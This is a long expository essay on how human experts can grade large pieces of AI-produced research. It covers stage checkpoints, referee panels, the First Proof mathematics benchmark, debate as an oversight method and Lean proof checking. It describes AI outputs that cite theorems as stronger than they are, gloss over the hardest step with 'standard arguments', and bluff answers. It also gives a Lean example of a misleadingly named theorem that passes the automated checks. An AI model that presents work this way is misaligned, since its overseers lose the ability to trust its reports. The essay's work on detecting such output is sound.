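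AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. They listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A list of defects has the same weakness as a list of separate criteria if nobody says which defect is fatal.

Two rejected papers are a small basis for conclusions about AI research in general. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They repeated the table-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw largely the same failures, though that agent found a real dataset with the relevant kind of drift. The study is more persuasive as a grading method. Reviewers who had spent months on a question could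 tell that the agent hadn't answered it, but few questions have such reviewers, and each review takes days.

### Checking between stages

An organizer can also divide the work into successive stages and have an expert approve each one before the next begins. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this in 280 complete runs of AI-assisted social science research on four datasets, ranging from a modern British health database to population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

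The main experiment had 200 runs, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In half of them, the model did everything from choosing a question to drafting the paper. In the other half, fixed programs prepared the data and computed the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, then the *identification strategy* (the argument for why the data can show cause and effect), and finally publication. The person approved the strategy before seeing the final estimates, so an exciting result couldn't sway them toward approving a weak design.

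Three reviewers with doctoral-level training judged by majority vote whether the study was feasible, the identification was credible, and the text matched the results. They weren't told which setup had produced each run. Their mean pairwise kappa was 0.67, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers each pass half the runs, a kappa of 0.67 means they agree on about 83 percent of them.

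Critical failures occurred in 72 percent of the unsupervised runs and 16 percent of the supervised ones. The gap was widest for the Qing registers, at 88 against 16 percent. The other 80 runs separated the effect of the human checkpoints from that of the fixed programs, with 20 runs in each cell:

| Share of runs that failed | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
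| Model writes its own code | 45% | 70% |

Checkpoints lowered the failure rate in both rows, but the difference in the upper row is between four failures and seven, which could easily be chance. The fourfold reduction in the main experiment therefore can't be credited to human review alone.

The 16 percent failure rate understates how often supervised runs produced no usable study. When the person at the last checkpoint refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the flaw went no further. In one such run, the model set out to measure how a Chinese rural insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. The two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. Early drafts played this down, and the person sensibly declined to publish. Of the 100 supervised runs, 35 lacked credible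 identification but only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 runs with that defect were counted as successes. The unsupervised model had no option to withhold a paper. Reviewers could also tell that a record ending in a person's refusal came from the supervised setup, despite the blinding.

Keeping bad studies from going further is still very valuable to someone who has to rely on the output. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at the checkpoints, so the effort required is unclear. Each run took the system only 20 to 25 minutes. In a six-week project, an expert at a checkpoint would have far more material to review, and a mistake approved in week one could affect all the later work.

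### Errors between the parts

Suppose one chapter of a report estimates a drug's benefit in patients over 65, and another multiplies that benefit by the total number of adult patients. Experts who grade the chapters separately can find both correct, because no rating task includes checking whether the first chapter's estimate applies to the population used in the second.

Both methods of division leave such gaps. In PaperBench, the order of the criteria gives a rough idea of which depend on which, but Starace and colleagues note that the rubrics don't specify the dependencies. In the Kosmos evaluation, experts who judged interpretations had instructions to assume that the findings behind them were correct. The 57.9 percent therefore measures whether an interpretation follows from its findings. If an interpretation rests on one data claim, and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance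 that both hold is

$$0.579 \times 0.855 \approx 0.50$$

With two such data claims behind it, the chance falls to 42 percent.

The remedy is to make the handovers into rating tasks of their own. For an invented six-week report with 400 claims, an organizer might proceed as follows:

1. An expert reads the whole report once, writes down its conclusion, and traces which claims it needs. This takes six hours and turns up 12 essential claims.
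2. Experts redo the work behind each of the 12, at two hours each.
3. Other experts check 60 of the remaining 388 claims, drawn at random, at 15 minutes each.
4. For each of 20 places where one part uses another's result, someone confirms in half an hour that the population, the units and the assumptions are the same on both sides.

The total is 55 hours. Checking all 400 claims at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours and would not cover any of the handovers. If the parts belong to different fields, the organizer can also assign them by specialty.

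The grades shouldn't go into one average. If $g_j$ is 1 when essential claim or handover $j$ holds and 0 when it fails, the report's score can be

$$S_{\text{report}} = S \times \prod_j g_j$$

where $S$ is the accuracy of the sampled claims. One failed essential item then brings the score to zero, however good the rest is. This is harsh on a report with a small, repairable slip, so the organizer should record which item failed. The rule is also vulnerable to graders' mistakes. With 32 essential items and a 2 percent chance of false rejection on each, a perfect report fails 48 percent of the time, so a second expert should confirm any failure before it counts.

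### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of this assumes that somebody can work out where to look for an error, and that an expert who looks there will see it. In 2020 the alignment researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which every step looks plausible and even someone who knows the conclusion is false can't locate the flaw.

*Debate* is a proposal for supervising AI in which two models argue about a question before a judge. In a recursive version, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks the one it thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. An honest opponent should win against a false claim by picking the part that contains the error each time.

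*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a problem arises when a debater splits a claim so that exactly one part is false and neither side can feasibly tell which. The standard example involves prime numbers. Suppose a debater insists that 8,051, which is 83 times 97, is prime. The debater argues that no number from 2 to 9 divides it, nor any from 10 to 19, and so on up to 89, the largest number that needs checking. Eight of these nine claims are true, and anyone with a calculator can find the false one. But with a 600-digit number, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing a factor. The honest opponent then knows that one of the ranges must contain a factor but has no practical way to find out which. If the debater has made 1,000 claims, the opponent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the false one.

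Nobody has shown how often models' research reports contain arguments like this, but the problem is familiar. An expert may be sure that a conclusion is wrong because it contradicts well-established results, yet fail to find the bad step in 300 pages. If the grading form accepts only errors with a page number, that expert has to pass the work. The form should also let the expert enter "conflicts with a known result; error not located" and name the result.

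Brown-Cohen et al. (2025) propose a different rule for debate. The *prover* still splits the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the *estimator*, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to pick the false one. To make progress, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is off, and the debate continues on that part. In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 0.1 percent chance of containing a factor. The old rule protected a prover that didn't know where the factor was, but under the new rule such a prover can't tell which estimate to challenge.

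If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability for a part is off by at most $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number of parts. With 100 parts, the error is at most 0.0001 for each part and 0.01 in total.

The guarantee assumes that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, and that the judge gets the smallest claims right. It also requires the argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts barely change the probability of the whole. That excludes a good deal of honest work. In a correct 400-step proof where every step is necessary, an estimator that doubts each step by a quarter of a percent arrives at

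$$0.9975^{400} \approx 0.37$$

for the whole. Each doubt is too small to be worth disputing, yet together they sink a sound argument. A conclusion with several independent lines of evidence is much more stable, since doubt about one line leaves the others standing. The result is also a theorem about idealized debaters, and the experiments with human judges have used simpler forms of debate. An organizer can still borrow the stability condition by asking the model to support its main conclusion in two independent ways, each short enough for an expert to check in full.

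## Using several experts, from one field or from many

A panel can draw its experts from one field or from several. If one mathematician misses an error in a proof, a second may catch it. If a report combines cardiology with statistics, a cardiologist and a statistician can each judge the part they understand. A panel of five experts from one field has five chances to catch an error, but if each expert comes from a different field, only one of them could recognize it.

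### Several readers of the same work

Suppose each reviewer finds a given error with probability $p$, and one reviewer's success has no bearing on another's. All $n$ reviewers miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.3$ and three reviewers, this gives $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$, or 66 percent. Getting to 90 percent takes seven reviewers.

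Medical journals have measured $p$ by planting errors. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, took a paper that the BMJ had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight, so $p$ was about 0.25. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports did not significantly change how many weaknesses they found.

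Ten years later, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33 percent. Two of the three groups of reviewers received training during the study, but it helped only slightly.

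These numbers come from unpaid reviewers of medical papers, so they are only a starting point for estimating how well paid experts would check AI work. They also count individual errors, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight. The share of bad papers that reviewers recognize as bad is therefore probably higher than 30 percent.

Some errors are also much easier to see than others. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' papers, the error that reviewers reported most often was biased randomization, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments by chance. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it. The formula above assumes that every error is equally visible, and it becomes too optimistic when that isn't so. At worst, the panel has a *shared blind spot*, an error that all its members miss for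 the same reason. If a share $b$ of errors is invisible to everyone and each reviewer finds any of the others with probability $p$, the panel's detection rate is

$$(1-b)\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

The table compares a panel that has no blind spots to one in which half the errors are invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer has a 0.6 probability of finding each remaining error.

| Reviewers | Every error found with probability 0.3 | Half invisible, the rest found with probability 0.6 |
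|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | just under 50% |

A single reviewer finds 30 percent of the errors in both columns, so an organizer who has measured only individual performance can't tell which column applies. The organizer needs to know that to judge whether a fourth reviewer is worth paying for.

High overlap between the errors that reviewers find suggests that they share blind spots, so more reviewers of the same kind won't help. In the left column, a second reviewer finds 30 percent of the errors that the first one found, and in the right column 60 percent. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. They multiply the sizes of two catches and divide by the number of animals caught both times. Suppose a proof has 20 errors and each reviewer finds six. Without blind spots, they will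 share about 1.8 errors on average, which gives an estimate of $36/1.8 = 20$. With blind spots, they will share about 3.6, and the estimate will be 10, which leaves out the ten errors that neither of them can see. Measuring the size of the blind spot requires errors that somebody already knows about.

An organizer can try to reduce it by making the reviewers less alike. They can come from different schools of thought within the field, or the organizer can give them different tasks. One might look up every citation, another might recalculate the numbers, and a third might try to build a counterexample to the main lemma.

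### First Proof: from a message board to referees

First Proof has the best-documented expert panels for evaluating AI work. In this project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. The project has changed its grading twice in 2026.

In February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted ten questions from the authors' own research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which they kept encrypted while companies and the public worked on the questions for about a week. There was no formal grading scheme. Since a question can have several valid proofs, an expert had to read an answer to grade it and couldn't just compare it with the authors' proof.

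Mathematicians discussed the answers on a message board, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organizers found that some were nearly impossible to vet. They also couldn't always tell how much a mathematician had guided the model. The department says at least six problems were solved. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says "maybe eight", along with "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Models cited real theorems as though they were stronger than they are, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. A message board is a poor way to find such mistakes because volunteers read what interests them. If nobody objects to a solution, it may be right, or nobody may have read far enough to find a mistake.

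For the second batch, which they graded in June, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited three referees for each of ten new problems. Abouzaid and colleagues gave every solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that only the editors knew which system had written it. They assigned two referees to a solution, or three if it looked intricate. Adding up the published verdicts gives these totals:

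| Grade | What it means | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the strategy | 19 |

The top two grades counted as passing, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

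Some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to imagine a competent mathematician fixing the gap. If the referee would trust the fix without looking at it, the revisions were minor. This is a good grading instruction because it asks for a decision referees already make in their ordinary work, rather than an opinion about the word "major". The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be graded minor revisions or better, however badly written or sourced it was. One solution passed only because of this rule. Its referees agreed that it shouldn't be published as it stood, because it was far too long and relied on a term it never defined, but the mathematics was right.

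The rule also made "minor revisions" hard to interpret, because the grade covered both proofs with a small mathematical gap and correct proofs with terrible citations. Three solutions to a problem by Richard Schwartz closely followed the arguments in one of his earlier papers without properly crediting it, and two of them even used the same labels as his diagrams. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited older work on the subject but not his. All three solutions passed, though a journal might have rejected them for plagiarism.

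The referees' reports also show that the solutions tended to spell out the routine parts in great detail but treat the hardest step briefly, often with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. All three referees noticed that one solution attributed to a real paper a theorem that was essentially the problem, then deduced the answer from it in a few lines. A referee with limited time should therefore start where the text suddenly becomes brief.

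### Three scores instead of one

In October, the third batch replaced the single grade with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. About 30 referees did the grading, again without knowing which system had written each solution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which later reused the problems, reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A system that declined to answer got zero.

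The negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing. As with raters who can answer "could not determine", a system that earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. Under the usual scoring, where wrong answers aren't penalized, it should always answer, and referees have to read its guesses too.

| System | Models used | Correct, out of 10 |
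|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Queried directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights are public | 0 |

Only Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer many of the problems. Three of its five solutions were correct, a lower share than the seven out of ten for GPT-6 Astra, which answered everything. Five solutions are too few to say much, but they give no sign that Siege's refusals made its answers more trustworthy than Astra's. The refusals did save referees from reading five more proofs.

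Separate scores kept information a single grade would have lost. First Proof (2026) reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. A mathematician who has to build on a proof needs this information, even if a user who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore it. First Proof also reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, but the comparison is approximate because the problems were new and the passing rule had changed.

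### How often the referees disagreed

For the second batch, the editors published a summary of each solution's reviews. According to these summaries, the referees who recorded a recommendation all agreed on 22 of the 39 solutions and disagreed on two. The summaries for the other 15 don't give each referee's grade, so there may have been more disagreements.

In the milder split, one referee called a solution essentially flawless, another wanted minor revisions, and the editors chose minor revisions. The other split was over a solution that relied on a "fact" from the literature. One of the solution's citations proved the fact only in a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They found some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the solution needed major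 revisions or should be rejected, and the editors rejected it. The editors chose the stricter grade in both cases, but this didn't change whether either solution passed.

This level of agreement is encouraging, but some of the solutions were easy to grade. Of the 19 that the editors rejected, at least seven were either openly incomplete or attempts to prove something false. The judgments also weren't fully independent, because the referees attended the same two-day meeting and could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification. And if all of a solution's referees missed the same error, the solution would still be recorded as a unanimous pass. To find out how often that happened, somebody would have to recheck the 17 passing solutions another way, for example by turning them into formal proofs.

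### Combining the verdicts

When referees disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts can matter as much as the choice of referees. Suppose several experts judge independently, each like the hypothetical expert from the first section, who catches 70 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One referee decides | 30% | 10% |
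| Two referees, and both must pass the work | 9% | 19% |
| Two referees, and one pass is enough | 51% | 1% |
| Three referees, majority decides | 22% | 3% |
| Two referees, and a third rules on any disputed objection | 11% | 2% |

The second row is *unanimity*, which accepts an answer only if every expert approves it. Two experts both miss a wrong answer with probability $0.3^2$, or 9 percent, but both approve a right answer only 81 percent of the time. With three experts, unanimity would lower false acceptance to 3 percent and raise false rejection to 27 percent.

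Requiring approval from both of two referees keeps out more wrong work than a majority vote among three, even though the vote needs another reader. If one of the three finds a real error and the other two don't, the majority passes the work. That is the wrong rule for a proof, because one real error in an essential step invalidates it however many people overlooked the error. Voting suits questions on which every referee has the same evidence and nobody can settle the matter by pointing to something specific, such as an error.

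It is better to ask the third person to rule on the objection. The last row assumes that this *adjudicator* reads only the disputed passage and the critique, and gets the dispute right 95 percent of the time. A wrong answer then passes if both referees miss it (9 percent) or if they split (42 percent) and the adjudicator errs:

$$0.09 + 0.42 \times 0.05 = 0.111$$

This accuracy is realistic because the adjudicator only has to confirm a specific flaw, not certify the whole proof. If the adjudicator instead reads the whole work and casts a deciding vote, the result is the same as a majority of three, at 22 percent. The method also requires objections that are specific enough to check, such as "Lemma 3 fails when the set is empty." If a referee only writes "I could not follow section 4," the adjudicator has to review that section from scratch.

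Abouzaid and colleagues used something close to adjudication in the second batch, where the editors read the reports and wrote a single verdict for each solution. In the third batch, the referees' scores were averaged, so a result near the cutoff can depend on how harshly one referee expresses a doubt rather than on whether the doubt is justified. If the published score is a plain average, two referees who give 1 and a third who gives −1 produce 0.33, and the solution doesn't count as correct. If the third referee gives −0.5 for the same objection, the average is 0.5 and the solution counts as correct.

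Averages work better for exposition, where there is no hidden fact to discover and referees simply differ in taste. Even then, more referees help less than one might hope if their tastes are similar. If the deviations of any two referees from the ideal score have correlation $\rho$, and a single referee's score has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

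With $\rho = 0.5$, three referees reduce the variance by a third, and no number of referees can reduce it by more than half.

The rule also affects the system's score. Suppose 60 percent of a system's answers are right. With the experts in the table, it scores about 52 percent under unanimity between two referees, 67 percent under a majority of three, and 63 percent with an adjudicator. Anyone comparing two evaluations should therefore check that both used the same rule before concluding that one system is better.

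### Experts who each judge a part

A panel catches a smaller share of errors when each member can judge only one field. Suppose five specialists review a report that covers five fields, and each catches 70 percent of the errors in their own field. If all five could judge the whole report equally well and missed errors independently, the panel would catch 99.8 percent of them. But only one specialist can judge any given error, so the panel catches 70 percent.

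Five favorable reviews can still leave a lot of doubt. If each part has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and its specialist catches such flaws 70 percent of the time without raising false alarms, a part that passes is flawed with probability

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9} \approx 0.032$$

If flaws occur independently, the chance that all five parts are sound is $0.968^5$, or 85 percent. To raise that chance, the organizer needs a second reader in each field, for a total of ten experts.

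This assumes that each specialist can approve or reject a part. When the question is which of several fields the answer lies in, specialists can often only rule out their own, like the cardiologist in the first section. Yin and colleagues developed a method for measuring a system's accuracy from these verdicts, which they call *partitioned human supervision*.

The method requires multiple-choice questions in which each of the $K$ options belongs to one specialist. For every question, the organizer picks one of the $K$ specialists at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says yes, the organizer has the right answer, which Yin and colleagues call an *ordinary label*. If the specialist says no, the organizer has a *complementary label*, which names one wrong option. Nobody tells the specialist what the AI system answered. The organizer just counts how often the system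 chose an option that a specialist had ruled out.

Let $A$ be the system's accuracy. When the system is right, it can't have chosen the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, which happens with probability $1-A$, it has chosen one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of them equally likely to be the one on the label. So the share $q$ of complementary labels that match the system's answer is

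$$q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad A = 1-(K-1)q$$

If each question has four options and a system chose the ruled-out option 10 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 0.10$, or 70 percent. The organizer can calculate this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The estimate is less precise than one from the same number of ordinary labels, because the formula multiplies any chance variation in $q$ by $K-1$. To match the precision of one ordinary label takes

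$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

complementary labels. For four options and 70 percent accuracy, that is 3.9, so an organizer who would have used 100 ordinary labels needs about 386 complementary ones. The cost rises with the number of options and falls as the system gets better.

### What the method assumes

The choice of specialist has to be random. If the experts could decide which option to rule out, they would probably pick the most absurd one, which the system also avoids. If the system then chose the ruled-out option only 4 percent of the time, the formula would report an accuracy of 88 percent for a system whose true accuracy is 70 percent.

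Specialists also have to be right about their own fields. If they fail to recognize 5 percent of the cases in their fields, some labels will rule out the correct answer, and the system will get no credit for choosing it. In the four-option example, the estimate would drop from 70 to about 67 percent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be uncertain or biased and that real fields overlap, and point to existing variants of the method for such cases.

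Finally, exactly one of the options has to be correct. If the patient's disease falls outside the panel's specialties, every specialist will truthfully say no, and the estimate will be meaningless.

It is also unclear when an organizer would need the method, because reliable specialists can settle a question completely if they are asked one after another. With four options, three refusals identify the answer, and settling a question takes 2.25 consultations on average. An organizer could therefore use 900 consultations to settle about 400 questions or to ask one specialist about each of 900 questions. If the system is 70 percent accurate, both plans have a standard error of about 2.3 points, provided that the second also uses the yes answers. Settling the questions has the advantage of showing the organizer which individual answers are right. Asking one specialist per question is more attractive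 when the system is very accurate or when sending the same case to several departments is impractical.

### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues tried the method on benchmarks with known answers and generated the specialists' verdicts from those answers, so no actual cardiologists or analysts took part. The experiments test the statistics but don't show whether specialists know what lies outside their fields. The table gives the model's estimated accuracy at sorting medical abstracts by type of disease and Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The plus-or-minus figures are average standard deviations within a run.

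| Task | Ordinary labels | Complementary labels | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| Financial reports (496) | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| Financial reports (3,269) | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |

The method worked well on the medical abstracts. On the smaller set of financial reports, the estimate from complementary labels alone had an uncertainty larger than the estimate itself, as the formula for precision predicts. At an accuracy of 21.7 percent with 16 options, one ordinary label gives about as much precision as 66 complementary ones, and Yin and colleagues had 15 complementary labels for each ordinary one.

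The combined column weights each estimate by its precision, so the noisy one counts for less. It gave the smallest uncertainty on all three tasks. The most practical result for an organizer is probably that a few complete answers, from a rare generalist or from a group of specialists who settle a case together, can stabilize an estimate based mostly on partial verdicts.

Yin and colleagues also used the partial verdicts for a kind of training. They ran two programs that automatically search for good ways to organize an AI agent's work, and scored each candidate by how well it avoided the ruled-out options. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. These results may slightly overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever performed better.

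Few large pieces of model work come as multiple-choice questions. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging as an exception, since the options are the components, and the engineers responsible for each one can say that the fault isn't in theirs. A 300-page report on drug policy has no such list of options, so its organizer has to go back to asking each specialist to judge one part.

### Where panels stop working

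The first limit on a panel is the number of people able to serve on it. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem in the second batch, choosing candidates from lists the problems' authors had suggested. One referee wrote that a solution about von Neumann algebras was "not really understandable except to the limited number of experts" in the area. Experts in such a small field have often learned from the same teachers and few papers, so they are also more likely to share blind spots.

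Model output can grow much faster than the supply of referees. In the third batch, GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 to produce, while 30 reviewers spent two days grading at most 45 solutions from all the systems. That is at least 1.3 referee-days per solution. The second batch took 60 referee-days for 39 solutions. At that rate, the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 referee-days, even if each were as short as a First Proof solution. A panel can grade only a sample of that much work.

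The handover errors from the previous section are especially hard to catch when the two parts belong to different fields, because the panel may have no member who knows both. One of First Proof's problems, about an equation for a randomly fluctuating quantity, shows how one piece of research can combine different kinds of expertise. Its authors needed four to five weeks and the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the long-run behavior and others knew how to prove the estimates that idea required.

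A rejected AI solution to that same problem made a mistake of this type by citing a result that holds *almost everywhere*, meaning with exceptions too rare to affect any probability, when the argument needed it to hold everywhere. The referees caught the mistake, but the editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding it. On a mixed panel, each specialist can list exactly what their part takes from the others and what it supplies to them. When the panel then compares the lists, the specialists concerned can see a difference like "almost everywhere" against "everywhere" and work through it together.

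Panels also fail when their members defer to one another. Suppose a second reviewer who sees that the first found nothing simply agrees with probability $c$, and otherwise reads the work properly. The chance that at least one of them finds a given error is

$$p + (1-p)(1-c)p$$

If each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of finding any given error ($p = 0.3$), two independent reviewers find 51 percent of errors. If the second reviewer agrees with the first without reading the work half the time, they find 40.5 percent. If the second always does this, they find 30 percent, the same as one reviewer. The organizer pays for two readings in all three cases, and the two reports agree more when the second reviewer checks less.

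The usual precaution is to collect written verdicts before the reviewers talk. They can then discuss the work and change their minds, but the organizer should keep the original verdicts, since only those show how independent the panel was. Banning discussion altogether would be a mistake. In the case of the missing "fact", the First Proof referees learned how serious the gap was by working together, which led them to conclude that the claim was probably true but would be hard to prove.

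Deference between fields is harder to notice because it feels polite. The cardiologist assumes that the statistician has checked how the study handled patients who dropped out, and the statistician assumes that this is a medical question. Each writes an honest, favorable report, though neither has checked. The organizer can list the claims on which the conclusion depends and ask every expert to sign the ones they personally checked. Any claim without a signature still needs a reviewer, however many experts have approved the work as a whole.

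## Long proofs: what experts check when a computer has checked the logic

A panel helps little when each member would need 15 weeks to read the proof. Mathematicians can instead rewrite the argument as a formal proof, as Thomas Hales did after a panel had given up on his proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that equal spheres can fill at most $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, or about 74 percent, which is the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of it joint work with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had around 300 pages of text and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was right but could not certify all of it, and an editor told Hales that they had "run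 out of energy". The journal published it anyway in 2005.

By then Hales had started on a formal version. He and a large group of collaborators finished it in 2014, using two proof-checking programs called HOL Light and Isabelle. Nobody now has to referee the 300 pages to know that Kepler was right, but a sceptic still has to read the theorem that the computer checked. It concerns any set of points that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. For every such set there is a number $c$ such that, for every distance $r \ge 1$,

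$$\text{number of centres within } r \text{ of the origin} \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}}\,r^3 + c\,r^2$$

Dividing both sides by $r^3$ gives, roughly, the share of a large ball that the spheres fill. That share is at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The $c/r$ term accounts for spheres that stick out at the edge, and it approaches zero as $r$ grows. A mathematician can confirm in an afternoon that this is Kepler's conjecture.

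The order of the words matters. If the theorem began "for every $r$ there is a number $c$", $c$ could be as large as the number of spheres. The inequality would then hold even with 10 percent in place of 74, and a computer would accept a proof of that too.

### What Lean checks

The AI systems described so far write their formal proofs in Lean, whose kernel accepts a step only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it. The kernel applies the same rules throughout a proof, however long it is, and rejects a proof with a missing step, even an obvious one.

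Authors can get around Lean's proof check in two ways. They can type `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will treat the claim as proved but print a warning. They can also declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. For example, an author who declared the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom could then "prove" it in one line.

Both tricks are easy to detect, because the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, accepts only solutions that contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's three standard axioms. These axioms are uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics. One, for instance, lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

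A theorem can pass all these tests and still not be the one its author claims. Here is a complete Lean proof with a misleading name:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_twin_primes :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → (p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and number theorists have tried for well over a century to prove that there are infinitely many of them. In words, the theorem above is that for every number $N$ there is a number $p$ such that *if* $p$ is greater than $N$, then $p$ and $p+2$ are prime. The proof picks $p = 0$. Zero is never greater than $N$, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the theorem is true but has nothing to do with primes. Replacing the arrow with the symbol for "and" would give the real conjecture.

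### Checking the statement

An expert who does the statement check has to go through the following steps:

1. Compile the code on a separate machine and list the axioms.
2. Find the final theorem and every definition it uses, down to those in Lean's standard library. Lemmas that appear only in the proof don't matter here.
3. Compare each definition with the usual one, including its conventions. In Lean, 1 divided by 0 is 0, and so is 3 minus 5 if the numbers are natural numbers.
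4. Test the definitions on familiar cases, and try to break the theorem. In the twin-prime example, the same proof works if "prime" becomes "equal to 7", which gives the trick away.
5. Compare the theorem with the abstract, the press release and the problem it supposedly solves.

The text to check is usually short, so an organizer can have several people read it. If one in ten statements is subtly wrong and each reader catches 70 percent of those, the chance that an approved statement is wrong is 3.2 percent with one reader and 0.3 percent with three independent readers. The benefit is smaller if the readers are likely to miss the same errors, for example because their textbook omits a condition.

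The difficulty of the check depends far more on the subject than on the length of the proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof was spread over roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the Lean version has about 43.1 million lines, which AI agents produced in 24 days under human direction. Mathematicians have agreed for decades on what the theorem states, which is that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite types or is one of 26 exceptions. This agreement makes the check easier, though somebody still has to confirm that the code defines all of these groups correctly.

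### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

On September 8th 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the prize problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a system of about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a smooth flow whose speed grows without limit in finite time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and verifying a Lean proof.

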